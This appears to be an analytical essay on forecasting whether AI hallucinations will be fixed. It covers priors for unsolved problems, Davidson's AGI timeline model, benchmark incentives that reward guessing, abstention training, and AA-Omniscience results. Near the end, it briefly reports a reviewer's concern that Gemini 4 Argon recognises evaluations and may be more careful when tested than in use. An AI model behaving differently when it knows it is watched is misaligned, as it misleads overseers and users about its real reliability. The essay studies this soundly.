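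The chance stays constant only while effort keeps growing. Suppose that effort has doubled every year for a long time and then levels off. The chance of success is 33% in the first flat year, 25% in the second and 20% in the third, so the Lindy effect returns. Optimism based on the effort clock therefore depends on budgets continuing to grow.

### Making room for "never"

Suppose a rule gives an unsolved problem a 50% chance of being solved each year, however long it has stood. If the rule were right, only about one problem in a thousand would remain unsolved after ten years of doubling effort. A problem that has lasted that long is therefore some reason to doubt the rule.

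Suppose an observer is 95% sure that a problem has a 50% chance of being solved each year, and puts 5% on this kind of effort never solving it. After three years of failure, the probability of "never" rises to 30%, and the chance of success the next year is 35%. After ten years, the probability of "never" is 98% and the chance of success is below 1%. If effort grew more slowly, so that the chance of success was 13% each year, ten years of failure would raise the probability of "never" only to 17%, because failure is weaker evidence when each year's effort had less chance of success.

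Laplace's rule leaves this possibility out because it spreads the prior evenly over every value of p, which gives no weight to p being exactly zero. Arbital points out that even in Laplace's day, "the Sun always rises" and "the Sun never rises" deserved more weight than other frequencies. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a rule that allows for this. It amounts to putting half the prior on the claim that the pattern has no exceptions. The published version of *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, by Wagenmakers and colleagues, discusses the rule. After n failures, it gives a chance of success next year of 1/(n + 2)², which is 4% after three years, 0.7% after ten and 0.04% after fifty.

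After three years of failure, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of success in the next year, and Haldane's gives 4%. The rules differ only in the probability they assign, before any work starts, to the problem never being solved. For an AI problem, "never" would usually mean "never by this approach", and somebody may still find another.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the most thorough attempt to repair Laplace's rule for use on technology. Davidson wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to estimate when somebody would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for no more money. He deliberately ignored what AI systems could already do. He imagined a person who had gone into isolation in 1956, when a workshop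 at Dartmouth College founded the field, and had since learned only how much work was going on and that nobody had succeeded. He then asked what that person should believe about when AGI would arrive.

After 64 failed years, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejected this because the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten. He let the chance in the first trial be 1/N, where Laplace has 1/2, and used the formula

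1/(N + n/v)

for the chance of success in the next trial after n failures. The number v, which he calls "virtual successes", determines how quickly failure changes one's mind. With v = 1 and a first-trial probability of 1/100, a hundred failures lower the estimate to 1/200. With v = 10 they lower it only to 1/110. Davidson mostly used 1.

To choose N, Davidson looked at classes of things that AGI might resemble. He found the most informative class to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed eleven past examples, which took a median of 75 years, and adjusted for having picked technologies that succeeded. This suggested a first-trial probability of about 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic reading. The rate at which technologies transform work and society suggested less than 1/130, and notable mathematical conjectures suggested about 1/170.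 He called all these arguments fairly weak and settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

With that prior, 64 years of failure only lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. Davidson concluded that anyone whose forecast was much lower than about 5% must have expected, before work began, that the task would take hundreds or thousands of years. He was sceptical of the argument that success is very unlikely soon because "we've been trying for ages and failing".

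He then counted trials by research effort instead of calendar years, treating each 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far as one trial. He set the first-trial probability so that the two methods would agree if AI research grew by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. He estimated that it was actually growing by 11% a year, which meant more trials per year and raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 to 8%.

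On his compute clock, one trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. To convert between the clocks, he used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. Researcher-years had roughly doubled over the same period, so he estimated that one doubling of research was worth about five doublings of computation. He combined this with estimates based on the human brain and evolution, some of which started the clock much later than 1956, and got 15%.

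Davidson's overall estimate in 2021 was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. At the time, the largest training run he knew of, for OpenAI's GPT-3, had cost around $4.6 million. He calculated that if nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025, the estimate should fall to 4.6%, partly because fewer years would be left. The lower figure does not reflect anything AI systems learned to do in the meantime.

His researcher clock is not the effort clock described above, in which each researcher-year counts equally. Davidson considered that version and rejected it. He used an economic model in which the level of technology, A, grows at a rate

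dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ,

where L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ is less than 1 and shows how far earlier progress helps or hinders later progress. In this model, A eventually grows in proportion to total effort raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). If every equal step in A has the same chance of producing the solution, we get the effort-clock formula with λ = 1/(1 − φ), so λ = 0.5 corresponds to φ = −1. Davidson assumed instead that every 1% increase in A has the same chance. Steady growth in effort then produces the same number of trials each year, and the effort clock runs at the speed of the calendar.

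For a problem that has survived fifty years of effort doubling annually, the first assumption gives a 50% chance of success next year, and the second, combined with the time-invariant rule, gives 2%. For a problem three years old, the gap is smaller, at 53% against 25%. Davidson favored the second assumption because impressive breakthroughs do not seem to become more frequent with each 1% of progress. He also thought that nobody knew the effort required to within several orders of magnitude, whereas the first assumption, by counting every researcher-year equally, concentrates the probability of success in a few decades. His reasoning is persuasive for AGI but less clearly right for a narrower problem whose solution might need only a large number of similar experiments.

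### Start dates and reference classes

All these rules depend on a start date, so the same history can give different answers. ChatGPT has been giving users made-up answers for about four years, which implies a 20% chance of a solution next year on the time-invariant rule. Counting instead from when Marcus began criticizing the underlying problem, about 25 years ago, lowers the chance to 4%.

Measuring effort instead of years removes most of this difference, because little of the work happened in the early years. If effort grew by 50% a year throughout, the chance is 38% counting from four years ago and 33% counting from 25 years ago. Davidson made a similar correction. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and counting every year since then equally cuts his estimate from 4% to 0.2%. When he weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological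 progress, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 trials, and the estimate was about 3%.

The choice of reference class is harder to defend. Moving the first-trial probability from 1/50 to 1/3,000 lowers Davidson's calendar forecast from 12% to 0.5%, and reasonable people could hold either view. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to his report, denies that a "first trial" is clear-cut and calls the number useless. Davidson could answer that everyone who forecasts from past failure assumes some such number, and that Laplace's 1/2 is a worse choice than most. That supports making the assumption explicit, but showing that 1/300 is right would require a record of how long comparable problems have lasted.

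### Priors that fail at the extremes

The time-invariant rule cannot be right at every timescale. For a problem that is one day old, it gives a 50% chance of a solution tomorrow and a 99.7% chance within a year, which are implausibly high for a serious research problem. *Rethinking Laplace’s Rule of Succession*, another LessWrong post, objects that Laplace's prior is uniform, so it treats p as equally likely to lie between 0.3456 and 0.3457 as between 0 and 0.0001. The second range should get more weight, since many processes rarely succeed.

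Sevilla and Erdil accept the limitation. They advise against using their rule when the record is much shorter than the period to be forecast, or when we already have good reason to expect a long wait. They regard it as safe once the record is long enough to overwhelm the prior. In Davidson's formula with v = 1, the failures matter more than the prior only when n is greater than N. Someone who initially gave hallucinations a 1 in 10 chance of being fixed each year would, after four years of failure, put the chance at 1 in 14, or 7%, which is low mainly because the initial estimate was low. Laplace's rule gives 17%.

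### Progress in steps

The rules treat a solution as a single event that either happens in a given year or does not. But many problems are solved in stages, and if several stages remain, the chance of success next year may be close to zero no matter how much effort goes in.

Davidson tested how much this matters by modelling AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order. He set this model and a one-step model to give the same chance of success over the first century. With ten steps, the yearly chance starts far below that of the one-step model, overtakes it after about 50 years, and then stays within a factor of about two of it. The two end up close together because the number of steps left is uncertain in the stepwise model, and only one may remain. This result supports using the simple rules for a field as old as AI, but gives little support for using them on a problem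 on which intensive work began a few years ago, because the models disagree most in the early years. If curing hallucinations takes several separate advances, the simple rules overestimate the chance of success next year.

Estimates based on years of failure are too pessimistic if most of the advances have already happened. If "solved" means no false answers at all, a year in which a new model halves the rate of false answers still counts as a failure. Davidson advised against relying on his method where people can measure how much progress they have made and how fast they are making it, as with the number of transistors on a chip. Researchers can measure hallucination this way by putting the same questions to successive models and counting the false answers. A trend in those counts is better evidence about the next few years than the number of years without a solution.

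## Were the laboratories trying to stop hallucinations?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how tests award points. If they are right, companies put much less effort into finding a solution than their budgets suggest, so their failure is weak evidence that the problem is difficult.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues prove that when a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes. Some answer must be right and the number of possible answers is finite, so at least one of them has a chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. A model that has no idea of somebody's birthday will therefore score better on average by guessing a date, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

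Deducting points for wrong answers changes this. If the people setting the test want an answer only when the model is more than t sure, they can make the penalty t/(1 − t), with zero for abstaining. A model with a chance p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For a question on which the model is 30% confident, the sums are:

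| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed (t) | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | Abstain |
| 3 | 75% | 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 | Abstain |

Penalizing wrong answers is not a new idea. India's engineering entrance exams deduct points for errors, the American SAT used to, and Kalai and colleagues trace the idea in automatic recognition to a 1970 paper. They propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. How cautious a model should be depends on its use, so without a stated penalty, a model that guesses more will score best under one rule and a model that abstains more under another. If the question states the penalty, a single model can in principle score best under every rule by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high.

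Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare models, from four public leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark replies out of ten. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a fabricated answer.

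Ten leaderboards is a small sample, and the researchers chose which ones to examine. Some tests reward abstention, including some in the larger collection behind one of these leaderboards. But Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more of them will not help much while the main scores discourage abstention. They also quote a 2025 survey of the field, which found that hallucination tests "have struggled to gain traction".

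### A fix that lowers the score

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether a known remedy would look good or bad to a developer. They used the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA and four leading models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The remedy was a consistency check, in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it abstains. A model that knows a fact should give the same answer both times, while one that is making something up will often give a different answer the second time.

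With no scoring rule mentioned in the question, Kalai and colleagues found:

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with check | Score with penalty of 1, alone | Score with penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The score with a penalty of 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so we can work out the error rates from the table. GPT-5 was wrong on about 44% of the questions without the check and about 14% with it. The check also removed seven right answers per hundred questions, but most people asking for facts would accept that loss to avoid about thirty wrong ones.

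A developer ranked on accuracy would see only the seven lost answers. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tie at 0.49, so if OpenAI adopted the check and xAI didn't, GPT-5 would fall to 0.42, behind a model that is wrong on nearly half the questions. With a penalty of 1, the same decision would put GPT-5 ahead by 0.28 to 0.02. (The experiment was not a controlled comparison between models, so these figures illustrate the incentive and don't settle which model is better.)

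When the question states the scoring rule, the check helps all four models at every penalty, even zero. For the zero-penalty case, the researchers changed the procedure so that the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains, and accuracy rises by one or two points. The result shows that a developer can build one system that follows whichever rule applies, but abstaining still loses some right answers even when the rule is stated.

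The experiment's results are also hard to explain by incentives alone. Telling GPT-5 about a penalty of 1 raised its score only from 0.05 to 0.18, well short of what the check achieved without a warning. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to everything. Someone who blames incentives could reply that years of training for accuracy had made guessing a habit. That seems plausible to me, but engineers would still have to train away a habit that persists despite clear instructions.

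OpenAI's smaller models give a more encouraging picture. Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini and got these results:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no scoring rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no scoring rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
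| GPT-5-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

GPT-5-mini is less accurate than the other model by default, but slightly more accurate when it is told to guess. Telling it to guess made it answer about 62 more questions per hundred and get about six more right, so it was right around 10% of the time on the questions it had been declining. It was right 43% of the time on the questions it answered without being told to guess. That is still less than half, but the difference shows that the model was evidently able to separate its stronger answers from its weaker ones.

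OpenAI released GPT-5-mini anyway. In this case at least, the pressure to score well on leaderboards did not stop a company from giving up some accuracy for far fewer errors.

### Training models to abstain

If rewarding guesses causes hallucinations, changing the reward during training should help, and several groups have now tried it. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to each question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Under a right-or-wrong reward, "I don't know" and a fabricated date score the same, so training does not favour the honest reply. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which came from Meta and two American universities and appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried the same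 reward and then a new, more elaborate one. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for abstaining to see how much it mattered.

The table gives some of their main results. "Wrong" means wrong answers as a share of all questions.

| Study and test | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues: Llama 8B, factual questions with documents to consult | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
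| | Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| | +1, 0, −1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Gao and colleagues: Llama 8B, factual questions from memory | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| | +1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| | Their own method | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Jha and colleagues: Qwen 4B, multiple-choice medical questions | None | 67.5% | 32.5% | Not offered |
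| | +1, 0.3, −1 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

Rewarding abstention cut wrong answers by more than half in every case. Its effect on accuracy depends on the baseline. Gao and colleagues say that their method removed 38.6 points of error while raising accuracy by 4 points, which is true compared with leaving the model untrained. But a rival competing for a leaderboard position would train the model for accuracy, and compared with that, the method lowers accuracy by nearly 14 points. The loss was under 4 points in Wei and colleagues' main example, but it averaged about 8 over their four tests of the same model with documents to consult.

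This drawback is partly due to a technical problem. Early in training, a small model gets many questions wrong, so when a batch of replies includes an abstention, the other replies are usually all errors. The abstention then scores best, and training makes abstaining more likely, even on questions the model could have learned to answer. Once the model abstains on everything, all the replies in a batch score the same and learning stops. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". Their remedy is to focus on right answers first, then reward abstention only on questions for which every reply in the batch is wrong.

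Jha and colleagues ran into the same trouble with Granite, a model with two billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). When abstaining earned −0.25, the model abstained on 7% of the medical questions. At 0 it abstained on 78%, and at 0.3 on all of them. A right answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a reward of 0.3 for abstaining should make a model abstain only when its chance of being right is below 65%. Granite's chance was presumably higher than that on some questions, since it had been getting 47% right. On open-ended mathematics the same model failed in the opposite way. It almost never said "I don't know" at the start, so training had few if any abstentions to reward, and its abstention rate stayed at zero.

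Researchers are still working on this. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a July paper on models that search for information, ties the reward for abstaining to how likely the model is to get each question right, and lowers that reward if the model starts abstaining too often. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), from August, proposes a fix for training that collapses when errors are penalized.

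These experiments used small models answering questions that a program can mark, and Jha and colleagues tested theirs on only about a hundred questions. I would not assume the same numbers for the largest models, or for a long report in which one sentence in fifty is false. Still, Jha and colleagues' training runs took about a day each and cut one model's errors by two thirds. That makes me doubt that the industry had tried everything and found that models cannot learn to decline. The experiments don't settle whether models can learn to decline *only* when they should.

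### What the companies had to gain

AI companies gain from winning customers as well as from topping leaderboards. Axios reported in 2025 that unreliability was holding back adoption of the technology and embarrassing its users. A database of court decisions involving fabricated material had more than thirty new entries for May 2025 alone. A company with a chatbot that lawyers and others could trust would have had customers waiting, whatever its leaderboard scores.

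Companies also did real work on the problem. Axios mentions Amazon's claim that one of its products filters out over 75% of hallucinated responses, research on automatic fact-checking at Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's advice to developers to let its model say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues say in OpenAI's announcement that the company is working hard to reduce hallucinations further. It would therefore be as much of an exaggeration to say that nobody was really trying as to say that half a trillion dollars went into the search.

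But customers can also reward guessing. Tim Sanders, an executive at the software marketplace G2, told Axios, "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption." He may be right about users. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions, and someone who got that many refusals might well switch to a chatbot that always had an answer, particularly if they never checked the answers. Still, this is one executive's opinion, and a study of what users do after repeated refusals would be much stronger evidence.

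Caution also takes more computing power, because the consistency check needs two answers and a judgement instead of one answer. The whole experiment cost Kalai and colleagues $2,779, which is cheap for research, but a company would have to pay for the extra computing on every question from every user.

If users prefer a confident guess, or if checking is too expensive, changing the benchmarks will not do much, because open rubrics leave these market incentives as they are. Kalai and colleagues' remedy depends on leaderboards being the main obstacle, which is the part of their case with the least evidence. They show that accuracy scores make a useful remedy look bad, but they do not document a laboratory that dropped a working remedy for that reason.

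It is also the part where the researchers' ties to OpenAI matter most, since a company that sells language models has reason to prefer that hallucination be blamed on how people test them than on "an inherent LLM deficiency". Who funded the work doesn't affect whether the mathematics is correct, and the code for the experiments is public. But OpenAI has published its models' results on several of the tests in the survey and could give a penalised score more prominence at any time, so it is partly responsible for the incentives its researchers describe.

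### If incentives caused the failure

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the problem is within reach, and a 50% chance that the companies made a serious attempt rather than letting their effort drift towards accuracy. Suppose also that a serious attempt would have solved a reachable problem 90% of the time and a diverted one 20% of the time, and that either had a 10% chance of solving an unreachable one by luck. After the failure, the probability that the problem is within reach falls from 50% to 33%. If the observer had been certain that the attempt was serious, it would have fallen to 10%. The probability that the effort was diverted rises from 50% to 63%, much as hearing no signal from the ocean floor made it more likely that the beacons on Flight 447 were broken.

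So the more one believes in the incentive account, the less the failure shows about difficulty. But it would be a mistake to go straight from there to optimism about the next three years, because bad incentives can keep an easy problem unsolved for a long time. Imagine someone who is confident that the laboratories could fix hallucinations if doing so paid. She thinks there is an 80% chance of a fix within three years if the rewards change soon and a 10% chance if they don't. If she puts the chance of such a change at 30%, her overall forecast is

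0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%.

She thinks the problem is easy but still expects it to last beyond the three years. Most of her forecast depends on the 30%, and she can learn almost nothing about that from the history of failed research. She would do better to watch what companies report. Kalai and colleagues mention one sign of change, a "net score" that deducts a point for each error, citing Anthropic's 2026 documentation of Claude Opus 4.6. But a company that changes its approach alone loses its place on the existing leaderboards, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

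### When should someone have picked up the money?

We should be a little suspicious of the hope that incentives explain everything, since one can invent a story about bad incentives for nearly any failure. We need a way to tell when "somebody would have fixed it by now" is a good inference. Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) discusses the similar question of when an individual can expect to spot and exploit what a whole system has missed.

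In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky retells the old joke about two economists who see a $20 bill on the pavement. One says it can't be real, because someone would have picked it up. On a quiet street this is silly, and the bill is worth picking up, because few people have had the chance to take it. But a bill that has been on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours is probably fake or glued down, because many people could have taken it and would have gained by doing so.

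Yudkowsky's best example of when to trust other people's failure to act is the short-term pricing of heavily traded shares. Thousands of clever people look for pricing errors, get rich if they find one, and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody can forbid them to trade. His contrasting example is the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars to the economy. Only the bank could correct the policy, and its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, so an expensive mistake that outsiders could see might last for years. When the bank changed course under a new governor, output grew by 2.3% after a period of decline. Yudkowsky admits that he cherry-picked the example, and one good year is weak evidence about the new policy, but the argument about who could act and who would gain doesn't depend on that evidence.

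The market for chatbots is between these cases. No laboratory needs permission to train a model to abstain, and one that did so would keep much of the profit if customers liked the result, so hallucination is not stuck in the way Japanese monetary policy was. But laboratories get much worse feedback than share traders do. A company learns its accuracy score in hours, but users don't complain about false answers they believe.

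The strength of the argument that "somebody would have fixed it" therefore depends on which fix we mean. A method that turned wrong answers into right ones would have raised scores on every leaderboard. One that turned wrong answers into abstentions, without losing right answers or costing much to run, would have eased lawyers' concerns without lowering a model's rank. Companies had good reason to look for both and no reason to hide them, so the fact that hallucinations persist is evidence that both are hard to find. But researchers already know several ways to build a model that makes far fewer errors and also declines some questions it could have answered. If few companies sell one, the most likely explanation is that they doubt enough people would buy it.

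## What has happened to hallucination rates?

No test of hallucination has run unchanged since 2023, so we have to piece the record together from several tests. Progress was uneven until late 2025. In 2026 the best models gave far fewer wrong answers, with the largest drop in Google's models. A model can make fewer errors by knowing more or by declining to answer more often, and companies have differed greatly in how much they relied on each.

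### The record up to 2025

The longest-running public measure comes from Vectara, the company that Amr Awadallah heads. Vectara gives a model a document, asks for a summary, and counts the summaries that contain something the document doesn't support. In its first results, from November 2023, GPT-4 made such an error in 3% of its summaries and one of Google's models in 27%. By early 2025 the best model was below 1%. Late that year Vectara switched to longer and harder documents, and several leading models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, went above 10%. The models had not got worse, but the old documents had become too easy to be very informative.

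Answering from memory is harder than summarising, because the model doesn't have the facts in front of it. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its older model o1 hallucinated on 16% of the questions in PersonQA, the company's own test of facts about public figures, while the newer o3 did so on 33% and o4-mini on 48%. But o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1 (59% against 47%). OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, both true and false.

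### How AA-Omniscience works

Most of the evidence since then comes from AA-Omniscience, a test launched in November 2025 by Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from tax and case law to medicine and programming. An automated system based on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models.

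The model has to answer without web access and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then grades the reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. The three scores are:

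- accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it has failed to give the right one. People often mistake it for the share of answers that are wrong. The rate's denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so a very knowledgeable model can have a high rate and still make few errors. To get wrong answers per 100 questions, we multiply the rate by (100 − accuracy) or subtract the net score from the accuracy.

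Two of Anthropic's models show how much this matters. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16% at launch, so it gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Fable 5, a much larger model, had an accuracy of 65% and a net score of 43 when Artificial Analysis tested it in 2026, so it also gave 22 wrong answers per 100. Its hallucination rate was 63%, much higher than Haiku's, even though it was right four times as often.

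A model can also get a low rate without knowing anything. In early September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that this net score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested at launch.

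Press coverage has confused these scores. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate because it had the best net score, but another Google model has a clearly lower hallucination rate.

### Google's models

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gave its hallucination rate as 88%, the same as that of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its accuracy was 14 points above the previous best, so it knew much more than its rivals, but when it didn't know an answer it still nearly always made one up. The unchanged hallucination rate alone would suggest that Google had made no progress on hallucination in a whole generation of models.

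By March 2026, Google had cut its model's wrong answers by nearly half while losing one right answer per 100. On that month's Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 56% and a net score of 16, which works out to 40 wrong answers per 100 and a hallucination rate of about 90%. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33, which works out to 22 wrong answers per 100 and a rate of about 50%.

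That is close to the kind of fix that had seemed hard to find after years of failure, and it took Google about four months. The scores don't show how Google did this or how much extra computing the new model needs.

Gemini 4 Argon followed at the end of September. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reported that Artificial Analysis put its hallucination rate at 15%, the lowest among leading models, compared with 54% for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI. In October Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark's questions, and Argon's rate on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is 4%.

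The table compares these results with those of other companies. We can calculate most of the wrong-answer figures from the published accuracy and net score. The last column gives wrong answers as a share of all right and wrong answers, which is closest to what a user would notice.

| Leaderboard | Model | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Hallucination rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
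| v1, November 2025 | GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 81% | 56% |
| v1, November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 48% | 46% |
| v1, March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 40 | 90% | 42% |
| v1, March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 50% | 29% |
| v1, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 86% | 39% |
| v1, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 73% | 26% |
| v1.1, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 69% | 24% |
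| v1.1, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 11% | 7% |
| v1.1, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 48 at most | about 2 | 4% | about 4% |

Argon's net score is outside the top three, and the third-placed model has 46, so Argon has at most 46. With a hallucination rate of 4%, that means at most about 48 right answers, and about 2 wrong ones if it is near that limit. If it gives fewer right answers, it gives slightly more wrong ones, but never more than 4.

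Argon therefore makes about a tenth as many errors as Fable 5.1 and gives at least 20 fewer right answers per 100. Whether that is a good trade depends on what an error costs. If we score each model by its right answers minus a penalty for each wrong one, and give Argon the benefit of the doubt on accuracy, we get:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Fable 5.1 | Carbon | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 | 48 |
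| 1 | 46 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 | 42 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 | 29 |

Fable 5.1 is the best of the three for someone who checks every answer anyway, but by far the worst if the answers go unchecked. Carbon gives only 9 fewer right answers than Fable 5.1, and about 17 fewer wrong ones.

xAI reached a low hallucination rate before Google did. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis gave its Grok 4.20 a rate of 17%, the lowest on the leaderboard at the time. But Grok 4.20 was outside the top three for net score, and the third-placed model scored 20, so Grok 4.20 answered at most about 32% of the questions correctly. A month earlier, the older Grok 4 had answered 41% correctly. This is much closer to the usual tradeoff, in which a more cautious model also gives fewer correct answers.

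### How far the test itself changed

Argon's figure fell from 15% to 4% when the benchmark changed, though the model stayed the same. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, dropped the 600 it had made public, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. The company warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

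The corrections may account for much of the fall. If a question's official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as hallucinating. A few such questions would hardly affect the rate for Fable 5.1, which makes many real mistakes, but they could make up most of a very cautious model's apparent errors. If Argon got about half the questions right on the first version, its 15% rate means 7 or 8 wrong answers per 100 questions, and correcting five faulty questions per 100 would bring it close to the later figure. Fable 5.1 went from 24 wrong answers to 22 between the same versions, which roughly fits. This is a guess, though, and the new questions may suit Argon better.

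Artificial Analysis has also used three different models as graders, replacing the first in the first half of 2026 and the second in August. According to the company's version history, the same model graded Argon both times, so only the questions differed. The comparison between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro is even safer, because both figures come from the same leaderboard.

We can roughly estimate how much the marking matters from models that stayed the same. Between November and March, Gemini 3 Pro's net score rose from 13 to 16, and the accuracy of GPT-5 and Grok 4 rose from 39% to 41%. These changes of two or three points are small compared with a drop of 18 wrong answers per 100.

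Artificial Analysis (2026) says that the August change moved most models by less than a point on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number. This is weak evidence that hallucination rates barely changed, because they made up only 4% of the index at the time. A grader that shifted a model's hallucination rate by ten points would have moved its index score by only 0.4 points.

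### Would the improvement show up outside the test?

A company could train a model to do well on this kind of quiz. Some evidence suggests that laboratories are not doing this in the crudest way, by training on the published questions. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 were almost perfectly correlated (0.991) and differed by 0.2 points on average. An average over 86 models could hide one that was trained on the public questions, but Argon also did better on a version that contained new questions and none of the old public ones.

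Google may have trained Argon to decline short, obscure questions, and the habit may not extend to other tasks. This possibility is harder to rule out. The test also makes declining easy by instructing models to admit ignorance, which few users do in their questions.

Reviewing Google's safety report on his blog thezvi in 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Argon is much more aware than earlier models of when it is being evaluated, and that nobody can tell how much this affects its results. A model that is more careful when it recognises a test would look better on a leaderboard than in use. He also complains that Google chose whichever older model made Argon look best in each comparison. He reports Google's claim that hallucination rates fell by more than two thirds. This is consistent with independent results from the first version of AA-Omniscience, where the rate fell by 70%, from 50% for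 Gemini 3.1 Pro to 15% for Argon.

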